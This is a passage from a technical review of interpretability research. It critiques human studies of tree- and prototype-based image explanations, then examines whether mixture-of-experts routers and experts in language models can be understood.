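But random guessing in a three-way choice would get about 200 of 600 right, or 33.3%. The tree's score is 39.5%, about six points higher. If the responses were independent, the difference of 37 correct responses is about three standard deviations, so it is probably not luck, but it is small.

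The saliency score is harder to explain, because 14.5% is almost ten standard deviations below the one-third expected from guessing. Wan and colleagues call the task nearly impossible with saliency maps, because a map usually highlights the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong. But people with no useful information would have to guess, and would score near 200 rather than 87. Either something steered people away from the wrong picture, or the real chance level was lower than a third, perhaps because some people gave no usable answer. In both cases, most of the threefold difference comes from the saliency group's unexplained low score.

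Even with the tree, people missed 363 of the 600 errors. Wan and colleagues point out that about 37% of the tree's errors occur at a final decision between two classes. The survey hid that decision, so nobody could have seen those errors in the path. If people guessed in such cases, they must have caught only about 43% of the remaining errors, in which the path they saw had already gone wrong, even though the pictures showed ordinary animals and vehicles.

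A better control would be the plain network's own output, grouped into broad categories. Adding up its probabilities for the animal classes could also give "animal, 90%". If people did as well with that as with the tree, the benefit would come from naming broad categories, which doesn't require a tree.

### Trust that the tree had not earned

The second survey used pictures so blurred that people classified only 163 of 600 correctly on their own. Another group saw the same kind of picture with two different suggestions, one from the tree with its path and one from the ordinary network with a saliency map. The tree was right in 30% of cases, the network in another 30%, and both were wrong in the remaining 40%.

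| | Responses out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the tree | 312 |
| Agreed with the ordinary network | 167 |
| Agreed with neither | 119 |
| Correct | 255 |

Wan and colleagues interpret this as people trusting the model more. But the two models were equally accurate, so accuracy gave people no reason to choose the tree almost twice as often. An explanation that helped people judge predictions would raise agreement with the tree when it was right and lower agreement when it was wrong. The survey reports only overall agreement, which could be just as high if the paths were simply more persuasive.

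People showed some over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. They followed a suggestion 479 times, but at least one suggestion was right in only about 360 cases, so they must have followed one at least 119 times when both were wrong. Still, they answered 42.5% of cases correctly, compared with the 30% they would have reached by always choosing the tree or always choosing the network, so they weren't following blindly. It isn't clear what helped them choose, because no group saw the two suggestions without explanations.

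The third survey measured preference by showing people a tree path and a saliency map for the same picture and asking which "expert" they trusted, if either. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree. The survey used only pictures for which both models made the same prediction. When that prediction was wrong, and people should have trusted neither model, the tree's share rose to 73.5%. This is evidence that people like paths, but it counts against the idea that paths help them spot errors.

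Explanations in ordinary prose can have a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on an AI's predictions more often. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's decisions did not become more accurate overall.

### Uneven certainty along a path

A path can also be useful without persuading anyone. The earlier search for ImageNet pictures with ambiguous labels used what Wan and colleagues call path entropy, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the decisions on the path.

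For example, suppose a path has three two-way decisions with probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.5. Their entropies are 0.19, 0.24 and 1 bit, so the path entropy is 0.81. Only the last decision is very uncertain, as one would expect if the picture contained two objects from neighboring classes. If all three probabilities are 0.75, each decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the path entropy is zero. Every decision is then uncertain, which may just mean that the picture is unclear.

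One of their examples is a photograph of two different animals. The tree gave the deciding split a probability between 30% and 50%, and every other split at least 96%. An ordinary ResNet18 confidently picked one of the two animals. Someone cleaning a data set could use this measure to choose which pictures to check by hand, and false alarms would waste only a little time. But the evidence is a small set of the highest-scoring pictures. Wan and colleagues did not measure how many of ImageNet's ambiguous labels the method finds, or whether it saves checkers any work.

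### ProtoTree in front of non-experts

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), who are not the group that built ViT-NeT, ran more demanding tests in *HIVE*. They compared four methods in 19 studies with 50 people each. ProtoTree and ProtoPNet explain a prediction by matching image patches to prototypes. The other two, GradCAM (a common kind of saliency map) and BagNet (which adds up evidence from small image regions), produce heatmaps.

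In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they chose the correct prediction from four, using only the explanations. The researchers used bird species and hid the species' names so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

ProtoTree's 511 splits and paths of up to ten decisions overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so for the four-way choice Kim and colleagues showed the model's decisions until only two were left. They asked people to make those two themselves by judging whether each patch was present, and the two answers led to one of four species.

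| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer in the four-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only pictures that the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%. ProtoTree had the lowest score. If its two decisions were equally hard and independent, people got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People also believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones.

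GradCAM did well, unlike the saliency maps in the *NBDT* surveys, but only when the model was right. On pictures the model had misclassified, people using GradCAM picked the true class 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Kim and colleagues tested whether ProtoTree's low scores might be due to people not understanding decision trees. They gave participants a simple tree and asked whether it had made a correct prediction. Participants answered correctly 86.5% of the time. In another version of the first task, participants went through ProtoTree's path and picked the first step they disagreed with. Although this follows the tree's structure closely, their accuracy was 52.8%, statistically no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

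The difficulty seems to lie in ProtoTree's individual splits. People rated how similar each patch was to the matching part of the picture, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). A person whose similarity judgments differ from the model's scores can follow the path but can't check any step of it, so the premise that a person can understand each decision failed for ProtoTree.

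*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these studies. It argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that *HIVE* hides the model's similarity values and groups prototypes by class, although many such models don't work that way. Noisy ratings would lower any correlation, so the first objection weakens the evidence from the correlation of 0.06. It matters less for the task of finding the first wrong step, where results were near chance even though participants didn't use such a scale. The participants were also not bird experts, and Kim and colleagues say a better test would use people who would work with the model.

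Despite these scores, people valued the explanations. Across all the studies, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2 points on average for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5, after they learned how they had done.

### Newer prototypes

Later studies of prototypes without a tree suggest which parts of ProtoTree's problem can be fixed, but in some of them people still tended to believe wrong predictions. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) added prototype explanations to networks that were already trained and tested the explanations with 60 people per data set. On birds, people accepted more of the wrong predictions (70.6%) than of the correct ones (61.1%). On ImageNet, they accepted 55.3% of the wrong predictions and 63.7% of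 the correct ones.

*CoProNN* (2024) had a slightly better result. People identified species in ten pictures, two of which came with a wrong suggestion from the model. They accepted 23.5% of the wrong suggestions when they saw prototypes and 29.3% when they saw only the suggestion. With two such pictures per person, that is about one fewer wrong suggestion accepted for every eight people.

Newer methods have made more progress in matching what people recognize in a prototype to what the model detects. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people to pick the region of a picture where the model had found a given prototype. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 60% and 52% for two other methods. Splits built on such prototypes might be easier to check than ProtoTree's, but participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was correct.

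An explanation may also mislead people if the model uses information from outside the parts it highlights. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested vision transformers that explain their decisions by parts or prototypes. These models lost most of their accuracy when they had to process each highlighted region separately from the rest of the picture. The paper's own model is built to process parts separately. In a pilot study that compared four methods with 33 people, this model's explanations led to the most correct answers about both the true class and the model's decision.

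*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported the opposite pattern to the *NBDT* surveys. Two groups of 25 people tried to predict what a simulated racing car would do, one group with prototypes and the other with no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures but did not increase their overall confidence, which is a better outcome by the error-detection criterion than higher trust would be.

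### Trees with readable splits

Trees do better in studies where each split tests a named quantity. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), researchers trained soft trees by gradient descent to balance a pole on a moving cart, then converted them into hard trees with one variable per split. Fifteen people worked out by hand what a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network would do in five situations. They were faster with the tree than with the network and rated the tree more interpretable and usable. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable, and when participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up.

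*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees with written descriptions of the same behavior, a stronger alternative than a network worked through by hand. Among 231 people, those who saw a tree predicted the agent's decisions better than those who read a text, averaging a little over one more correct answer. People with more computing experience preferred trees more strongly, so the benefit may be smaller for the general public.

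Both studies support the claim that people can simulate a small hard tree with readable splits. Neither tested whether people notice when the tree is wrong, and the apartment experiments showed that people who can simulate a model don't necessarily notice its mistakes. *ReShap* (2026) also has people infer a tree's actions, in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, and records their accuracy, speed and trust. But its 50 participants see only one kind of model, so the study can't show whether a tree is easier to follow than other models.

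### Do the steps themselves help?

Most of these studies change several things at once, such as the model, the features and the form of the explanation. Two recent studies come closer to isolating the effect of breaking a decision into steps, although neither uses a decision tree in the strict sense.

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others followed its intermediate steps, verifying one part of the claim at a time. The steps made people more critical, which helped when the AI's advice was misleading. But they did not improve overall accuracy or make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, because people who relied on it less could also reject good advice. Asking people to think harder about the evidence at each step made the results worse, probably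 because it was too much work.

*HiBRIDGE* (2026) compares a hierarchical model with a flat one. Its neural networks choose whom a robot should address in a group conversation and what kind of remark it should make. The flat version chooses both at once, while the hierarchical version makes a sequence of smaller decisions, and its explanations describe them. Twenty people each compared the two versions' explanations on four video clips. They preferred the hierarchical one 45 times and the flat one 23 times, and in the other 12 cases they accepted both or neither.

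The hierarchy made no clear difference on the other measures. Satisfaction ratings were 3.59 for the hierarchical explanations and 3.34 for the flat ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither type of explanation made people more accurate than no explanation at predicting whom the robot would address and what it would say. The sample was small, and the researchers suggest the task may have been too hard, because several replies were often reasonable at the same point in a conversation.

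## Mixture-of-experts layers in language models

Many current language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which derive from the hierarchical mixture of experts. Jordan and Xu hoped that dividing a task among several models would make networks easier to understand. The layers in language models have gates and experts but usually no tree to organize the experts, so whether the division makes a model easier to understand depends on whether people can tell what each expert does.

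### Inside a sparse layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

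A sparse mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of one. It also has a gate, whose usual name in language models is the router. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. The router computes a score w_i·x for each expert i, where x is the token's hidden state and w_i is a vector of weights for that expert.
2. It keeps the K highest scores and drops the rest.
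3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights g_i that sum to one.
4. The K selected experts process the token. The layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ g_i E_i(x), to the hidden state.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and K is 2. A softmax over the two highest scores gives those experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer skips the other two. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, apply the softmax before dropping any experts, because this tends to work slightly better. The weights would then be 0.64 and 0.24, so the layer would use the same experts but add less to the hidden state.

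*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the layer's output as the same weighted sum that Jordan and Jacobs used, with a weight of zero for every unselected expert. Some recent models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. They are meant to learn what all tokens need, so that the other experts can specialize.

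| | HME | Sparse mixture-of-experts layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Softmax of weighted sums | The same, but keeping only a few experts |
| What the gate reads | The original inputs | Features computed by earlier layers |
| Experts used per input | All | A few |
| An expert's output | A prediction | A change to the token's hidden state |
| Arrangement | One tree | Usually a flat set, repeated in many layers |
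| Training | EM or gradient steps | Backpropagation, usually with a balancing penalty |

### Keeping every expert in use

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse version of the layer and found that the router tends to settle on the same few experts. These experts then get the most training, which makes the router favor them even more.

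To prevent this, they added a penalty based on each expert's importance, which is the sum of its gate weights over a batch of training examples. The penalty is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the importances to their mean, times a constant. If four experts each have an importance of 10, the penalty is zero. If one has 37 and the others have 1 each, the penalty is 2.43 times the constant.

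Experts with equal importance can still process different numbers of tokens, because one may receive a few tokens with large weights while another receives many with small ones. A second penalty therefore evens out the number of tokens per expert. That number has no usable gradient, so Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the router's scores and used each expert's probability of selection instead.

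Adding both penalties reduced the busiest expert's load from 17.8 times the average to 1.14 times, and lowered the model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 35 is the uncertainty of choosing among 35 equally likely words.

Frosst and Hinton's penalty for unbalanced splits serves the same purpose in a tree. Both penalties push the model towards an even division whether or not the data divide evenly, so part of the division reflects the requirements of training and hardware instead of the subject matter.

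### The two-level gate of 2017

Shazeer and colleagues used flat layers, in which one router scores every expert, and also two-level layers. In a two-level layer, a primary gate selects groups of experts and a secondary gate within each selected group selects the experts:

y = Σ_i Σ_j G_primary(x)_i · G_i(x)_j · E_ij(x)

This is the formula for an HME with two levels of gates, except that most of the weights are zero. In the experiments, the primary gate selected two groups and each secondary gate selected two experts, so four experts processed each token.

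The hierarchy made very large layers practical. Each group of experts ran on one device, and in the first set of language models the primary gate had 16 branches because the researchers had 16 GPUs. In the only direct comparison, with 256 experts, the flat layer reached a perplexity of 35.7, slightly better than the two-level layer's 36.0. Two-level layers with 1,024 and 4,096 experts reached 34.6 and 34.1. The improvement came from having more experts, and Shazeer and colleagues reported no need for deeper hierarchies.

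Shazeer and colleagues found experts with recognizable roles. In a translation model with 2,048 experts per layer, they listed the words that gave an expert its highest gate weights. One expert handled words about research and innovation. Another handled the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "assume a leadership", and a third handled words for speed, like "rapid", "swift" and "quick". The layer had two levels of gates, but they described only individual experts, not what the experts in a group had in common.

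Their models placed the sparse layer between recurrent layers, which read text one word at a time. According to *Mixture of Tokens* (2023), researchers first put such layers into a transformer in 2020, and a later model with 1.6 trillion parameters simplified the design by sending each token to a single expert. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes selecting the top K experts as the de facto standard by 2025. The usual router scores all the experts in its layer at once, and the model repeats this from layer to layer.

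### Why a route through the layers is not a path through a tree

Each mixture-of-experts layer in a language model has its own router, which scores that layer's experts using the token's current hidden state (*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, 2026). The same routers select from the same experts for every token, whichever experts processed it earlier. The model makes these routing decisions one after another, so a token's sequence of experts looks like a path. In a tree, however, each decision determines which decision comes next, and inputs that take different branches never meet again.

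Suppose the tokens "river" and "loan" go to different experts in the first layer. In the second layer, both may go to expert 12, which applies the same weights to both. The first routing decision can affect the second only by changing the hidden state, which also contains whatever attention and earlier layers have added.

One could draw every possible route as a tree by copying all the later routers and experts under each earlier choice. Aytekin's conversion of ReLU networks takes the same approach and has the same drawback, which is the size of the tree. A single layer that selects 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible selections, compared with 32,768 leaves in each depth-15 tree of the 2015 ImageNet forests.

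| Model | Experts selected per layer | Possible selections in one layer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 28 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.4 trillion | 48 |

There are about 10^154 possible routes through OLMoE's 16 layers, though actual text can only ever use a tiny fraction of them. OLMoE has only 1,024 experts in total, and someone who knew what each of them did would not need a list of combinations.

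But even a complete route would not determine the output, because the experts in a language model are networks whose outputs vary with the token. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a router can approximate any bounded continuous function even if every expert gives a constant output, provided there are enough experts. In that case routing alone determines the output, as it does in a tree with constant leaves. The experts in a language model are more like expert leaves, and one token passes through 128 of them in OLMoE. The interpretability argument therefore rests on the hope that each expert has a role that people can describe.

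### Are neurons inside experts easier to read?

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports the most extensive test so far. It compares experts with dense feed-forward networks, which process every token. In both, a neuron (an intermediate value the network computes) is hard to interpret if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Such neurons are common because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition. An expert processes only some of the tokens, so it may need superposition less.

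Herbst and colleagues used 12 models, six with sparse layers and six without. They chose 58 concepts of four kinds: parts of speech such as verbs, features of the typesetting language LaTeX such as superscripts, features of computer code such as function definitions, and simple properties of text such as containing a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept.

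Herbst and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect concepts from the activity of a network's neurons. Each probe could use only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the researchers chose those whose average activity differed most between examples with and without the concept. The network represents a concept cleanly if one neuron is enough to detect it, whereas accuracy that keeps rising with more neurons means the concept is spread across them.

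They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Probes that used one neuron often scored close to their maximum on experts but did much worse on dense networks. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. It appeared for all four kinds of concept and was larger for models that select a smaller share of their experts. Probes on Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than probes on Qwen3, which selects a sixteenth.

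Herbst and colleagues also compared models from the same family, because more parameters alone might have explained the advantage. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all 7 billion.

### How the comparison favors experts

The way Herbst and colleagues selected scores makes these results hard to interpret. For every concept, they trained probes on all the layers of a dense model, or on all the experts of a sparse one, and reported the best score. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts. The best of 1,024 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 32 even if the typical expert scores no higher than the typical layer.

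Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. An expert that receives mostly LaTeX is tested on finding superscripts within LaTeX, rather than in the broader mix of text that a dense network processes. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. This filtering can also skew the balance of positive and negative examples. If nine in ten of an expert's tokens were positive, a probe that labelled every token positive would have an F1 of 0.95.

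Filtering also leaves fewer tokens for testing. Each of Mixtral's 256 experts receives on average a quarter of the 5,000 tokens, or 1,250, and a quarter of those are used for testing, so the average test set has about 312 tokens. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts, and its average test set has only about 78. Sparser routing therefore means more candidates and smaller test sets, and both raise the highest score expected by chance. This might explain part of the trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would measure this effect.

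Filtering the tokens makes sense because an expert's neurons process only the tokens routed to that expert. A neuron that reliably marks superscripts among those tokens is useful to a researcher, even if it would have failed on ordinary prose. But the router is then part of the explanation, so the researcher also has to know which tokens it sends to that expert.

### A label for every expert

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe whole experts. They ran 2 million tokens through the models in 32-token passages and ranked the passages by how strongly each expert changed the hidden state. They gave a language model 20 of an expert's top 40 passages and the tokens that the expert made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. The scoring model then used only that label to try to separate ten of the remaining top passages from ten that belonged to other experts.

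Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The labels describe narrow functions. One OLMoE expert completes chemical and biological suffixes such as "-amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks.

One label that failed described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the expert's 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also completed web addresses and words such as "jungle", so the label missed 70% of the test passages that belonged to the expert.

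To check that the experts affect the output, Herbst and colleagues took 30 OLMoE experts and wrote 20 test sentences for each, based on its label. For example, the final "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" should activate one expert, which should then make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

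This confirms that the labels predict routing much better than chance. However, OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer, so being among the top eight contributors means little more than being selected. Herbst and colleagues also calculated the contributions without switching any experts off. Switching an expert off and checking whether "room" becomes less likely would be a stronger test, and they recommend such tests.

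### Several jobs in one expert

A label based on an expert's strongest passages may miss most of what the expert does. An average OLMoE expert processes one-eighth of all tokens, or 250,000 of the 2 million. Its label comes from 20 of its top 40 passages, out of 62,500 in total, and the positive examples in the test come from the same 40.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that experts have several unrelated specialties, which they call superposed specialization. Text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. These could be similar, such as anatomy and diseases, or dissimilar.

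They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle dissimilar subjects. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons without much interference, for the same reason that unrelated concepts can share a neuron. Second, the penalties for uneven use of the experts may split up a subject. If a training batch contains only a few subjects and the router has to use all the experts equally, it must spread each subject over many of them. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, because its batches of 4 million tokens probably cover many subjects.

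To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states down into features. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if they shared a subject, and into about 16.6 groups on average if they had nothing in common, assuming groups of equal size. The actual averages were 10.8 for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Experts are more coherent than a random collection of features, but closer to random than to a single subject. One expert, for example, handled both C programming commands and "spices and herbs". The method may exaggerate this variety because it assigns each feature to at most one expert, which splits any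 subject that two experts share.

Each explanation in *RouterInterp* covers several specialties of an expert. For each expert, the method takes 45 features and collects passages in which the feature is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it did not. A language model combines these into one description. Another model uses the description to judge new passages, only 15% of which contain tokens routed to the expert.

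| Explanation based on | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| An expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest effect (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features (*RouterInterp*) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The method that had produced scores above 0.8 did little better on this test than always answering "yes". For 19% of the OLMoE experts, its descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. Lasy and colleagues point out that the two tests measure different things. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. They also took their positive passages from where an expert responded most strongly, while *RouterInterp* samples from all the tokens that the router sends to the expert.

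Both results can be true, because an expert may have one recognizable function when it affects the hidden state most and many other functions the rest of the time. The *RouterInterp* test is more relevant to why the router chose an expert for a particular token, and an F1 of 0.49 or 0.60 leaves many of those decisions unexplained. Its descriptions also grow longer as they cover more features, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from making them more complex.

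### Words, subjects or tasks

Before these papers appeared, researchers disagreed about what experts specialize in. The developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek reported specialization by subject, such as biology or code. Mixtral's developers saw no obvious patterns by topic. Like other researchers, they found that routing depended more on individual tokens and syntax. Herbst and colleagues present their task specialists as resolving this dispute.

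Besides the labels, they use a measurement to argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how much the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers of OLMoE, the difference was much greater with 5,000 clusters than with 10.

Some of this gap is mathematically inevitable, because merging clusters can only hide differences. Finer clusters would raise the score of an expert that promoted a few specific biology words, but also of one that promoted many biology words with slightly unusual frequencies. So the low score with 10 clusters is better evidence that experts don't specialize in broad subjects than the high score with 5,000 is that they specialize in narrow tasks.

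Routing seems to separate languages more in the early and late layers, and subjects more in the middle layers. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how four models route the same texts in English and other languages. Routing differed most in the early and late layers and least in the middle ones, where the languages shared many experts. The routing of medical and mathematical texts differed most from that of general text in the middle layers, although this pattern was weaker.

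OLMoE tended to score lower on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing differed more from that of English, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.95. To test whether the experts shared with English affected performance, Bandarkar and colleagues made the routers favor middle-layer experts that were especially active on English texts about mathematics or medicine. Scores in other languages rose by 1 to 2% across three models and more than 15 languages. Similar interventions in other layers only reduced performance.

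Because this experiment changed the routing, it is better evidence of an expert's role than a label or a correlation. But an expert that helps with mathematics may help with many other things. Lasy and colleagues make this point about several findings of apparent specialization, including one that removing certain experts stops a model from refusing unsafe requests. These findings show only that an expert takes part in a behavior.

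Experts can specialize by task. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with one sparse layer can solve an artificial language task by giving each expert its own subtask, and finds such specialization in experiments on synthetic data. Natural text does not come divided into subtasks, so the proof gives little indication of how a real model learns to divide work among its experts.

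### Routers designed to be read

Some researchers have tried to build interpretability into the layer. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give every expert an anchor, a learned vector a_i of the same length as the hidden state. The router scores an expert by the cosine of the angle between the anchor and the hidden state, multiplied by a learned constant τ:

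score_i = τ · (x·a_i) / (‖x‖ ‖a_i‖)

They argue that every decision can then be traced to a similarity between the token and an anchor. In one example, "film" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens included "film" and "movie", and "December" to one whose top tokens were names of months. But "1995" went to an expert whose top tokens were "Tri", "cost" and "red".

A cosine router differs only slightly from an ordinary one. The ordinary score, w_i·x, also compares the hidden state x with one vector w_i per expert, and equals their cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. The length of x is the same for every expert, so the two routers can rank experts differently only if the w_i differ in length. Both scores measure how well a token matches an expert's vector, but researchers still have to work out what that vector represents.

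Ternovtsii and Bilak found a similar result in their own comparison. They trained small models with four layers and 256 experts per layer, changing only the router. Perplexity was 12.57 with anchors and 12.45 with the ordinary router. Tokens sent to the same expert were about equally similar in meaning under both routers, with scores of 0.362 and 0.361 from a separate language model. Three language models also rated the coherence of nearly all the experts on a scale of 1 to 10. Their ratings were 0.12 to 0.18 points higher for the anchor version, which was not a statistically significant difference. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training method affects specialization more than the form of the router does.

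The raters classified 44 to 54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and 18 to 37% as specialists in meaning. The name "semantic anchor" therefore doesn't describe most of what the anchors learned to detect.

A more radical approach uses so many small experts that each needs only one specialty. Monet and MoE-X, two designs from 2025, aim at interpretability in this way. Lasy and colleagues credit Monet with showing that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. This fits their theory, since each expert then has fewer specialties. They object, however, that this approach to interpretable routing takes more experts than is efficient, and more than strong open models normally have. Anyone interpreting such a layer also has many more experts to learn about.

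### Groups and trees in recent routers

A hierarchy could reduce that burden if its upper decisions were interpretable. A reader could then learn what a few groups of experts do before looking at individual experts, as in an HME or a neural-backed tree. Several designs from 2025 and 2026 have two levels, but most use them for efficiency, as Shazeer and colleagues' gate does.

*Breaking the MoE LLM Trilemma* (2025) describes a router that picks a group of experts and then selects experts inside it. With 64 experts in eight groups of eight, the router computes 16 scores instead of 64. This is a branching decision, because choosing a group rules out the experts in the other groups.

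Molodtsov and colleagues also divide the experts into groups, often one per GPU, but their router selects a fixed number of experts from every group. In their largest model, it selects 2 of 16 experts from each of four groups. This reduces the number of possible selections from 4.4 billion to about 207 million, but the router sends every token to every group, so there is no choice between groups to interpret.

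Molodtsov and colleagues show an example from an image model in which one group attends to light-colored objects, such as a white shirt, and another to dark ones, such as a suit. They suggest that groups could become useful units for interpretability but leave that to future work.

In two other designs, the upper decision has a name because researchers chose its categories in advance. The router in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) learns from labels to send each token either to experts for understanding or to experts for generating content. *Entropy-Aware Domain-Routed Mixture-of-Experts Speech-LLM Framework* (2026) first classifies speech into broad types, such as adult or child, and then into finer ones, such as age groups. Like the class groups in DecisioNet, these categories specify what the routers should separate, and the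 routers' error rates measure how accurately they do so. Because the method relies on known categories, it can't reveal divisions that nobody had thought of.

Fast feedforward networks come closest to putting an actual tree into a transformer. *Fast Feedforward Networks* (2023) replaces a feed-forward network with a binary tree that has a small network at each leaf. Choosing one of 1,024 leaves takes about ten decisions. *Enhancing Fast Feed Forward Networks with Load Balancing and a Master Leaf* (2024) uses soft routing during training and hard routing afterwards, and adds a loss term to make the decisions firmer.

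*Exponentially Faster Language Modelling* (2023) estimated how much computation this could save in GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Each of GPT-3's feed-forward networks has 49,152 neurons. A replacement tree of depth 15 would have 65,536, but any one token would use only 16 of them. The paper did not train such a model, and it qualifies the estimate with "if trainable".

*Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026) trained GPT-style models whose layers contain several such trees side by side. Every node that a token visits adds its own vector to the output, so the output depends on the whole path, not just the leaf. The path within one tree is short and exact, but a token follows a path through every tree in the layer, which causes the same difficulty as in a forest. The next layer then has new trees that all tokens share.

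Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the learned upper decisions in any of these language-model layers have a meaning people can recognize. Wan and colleagues' test on unseen classes would be easy to adapt. A researcher could guess that one branch handles code and the other prose, then count how many tokens from new passages of each kind take the expected branch.
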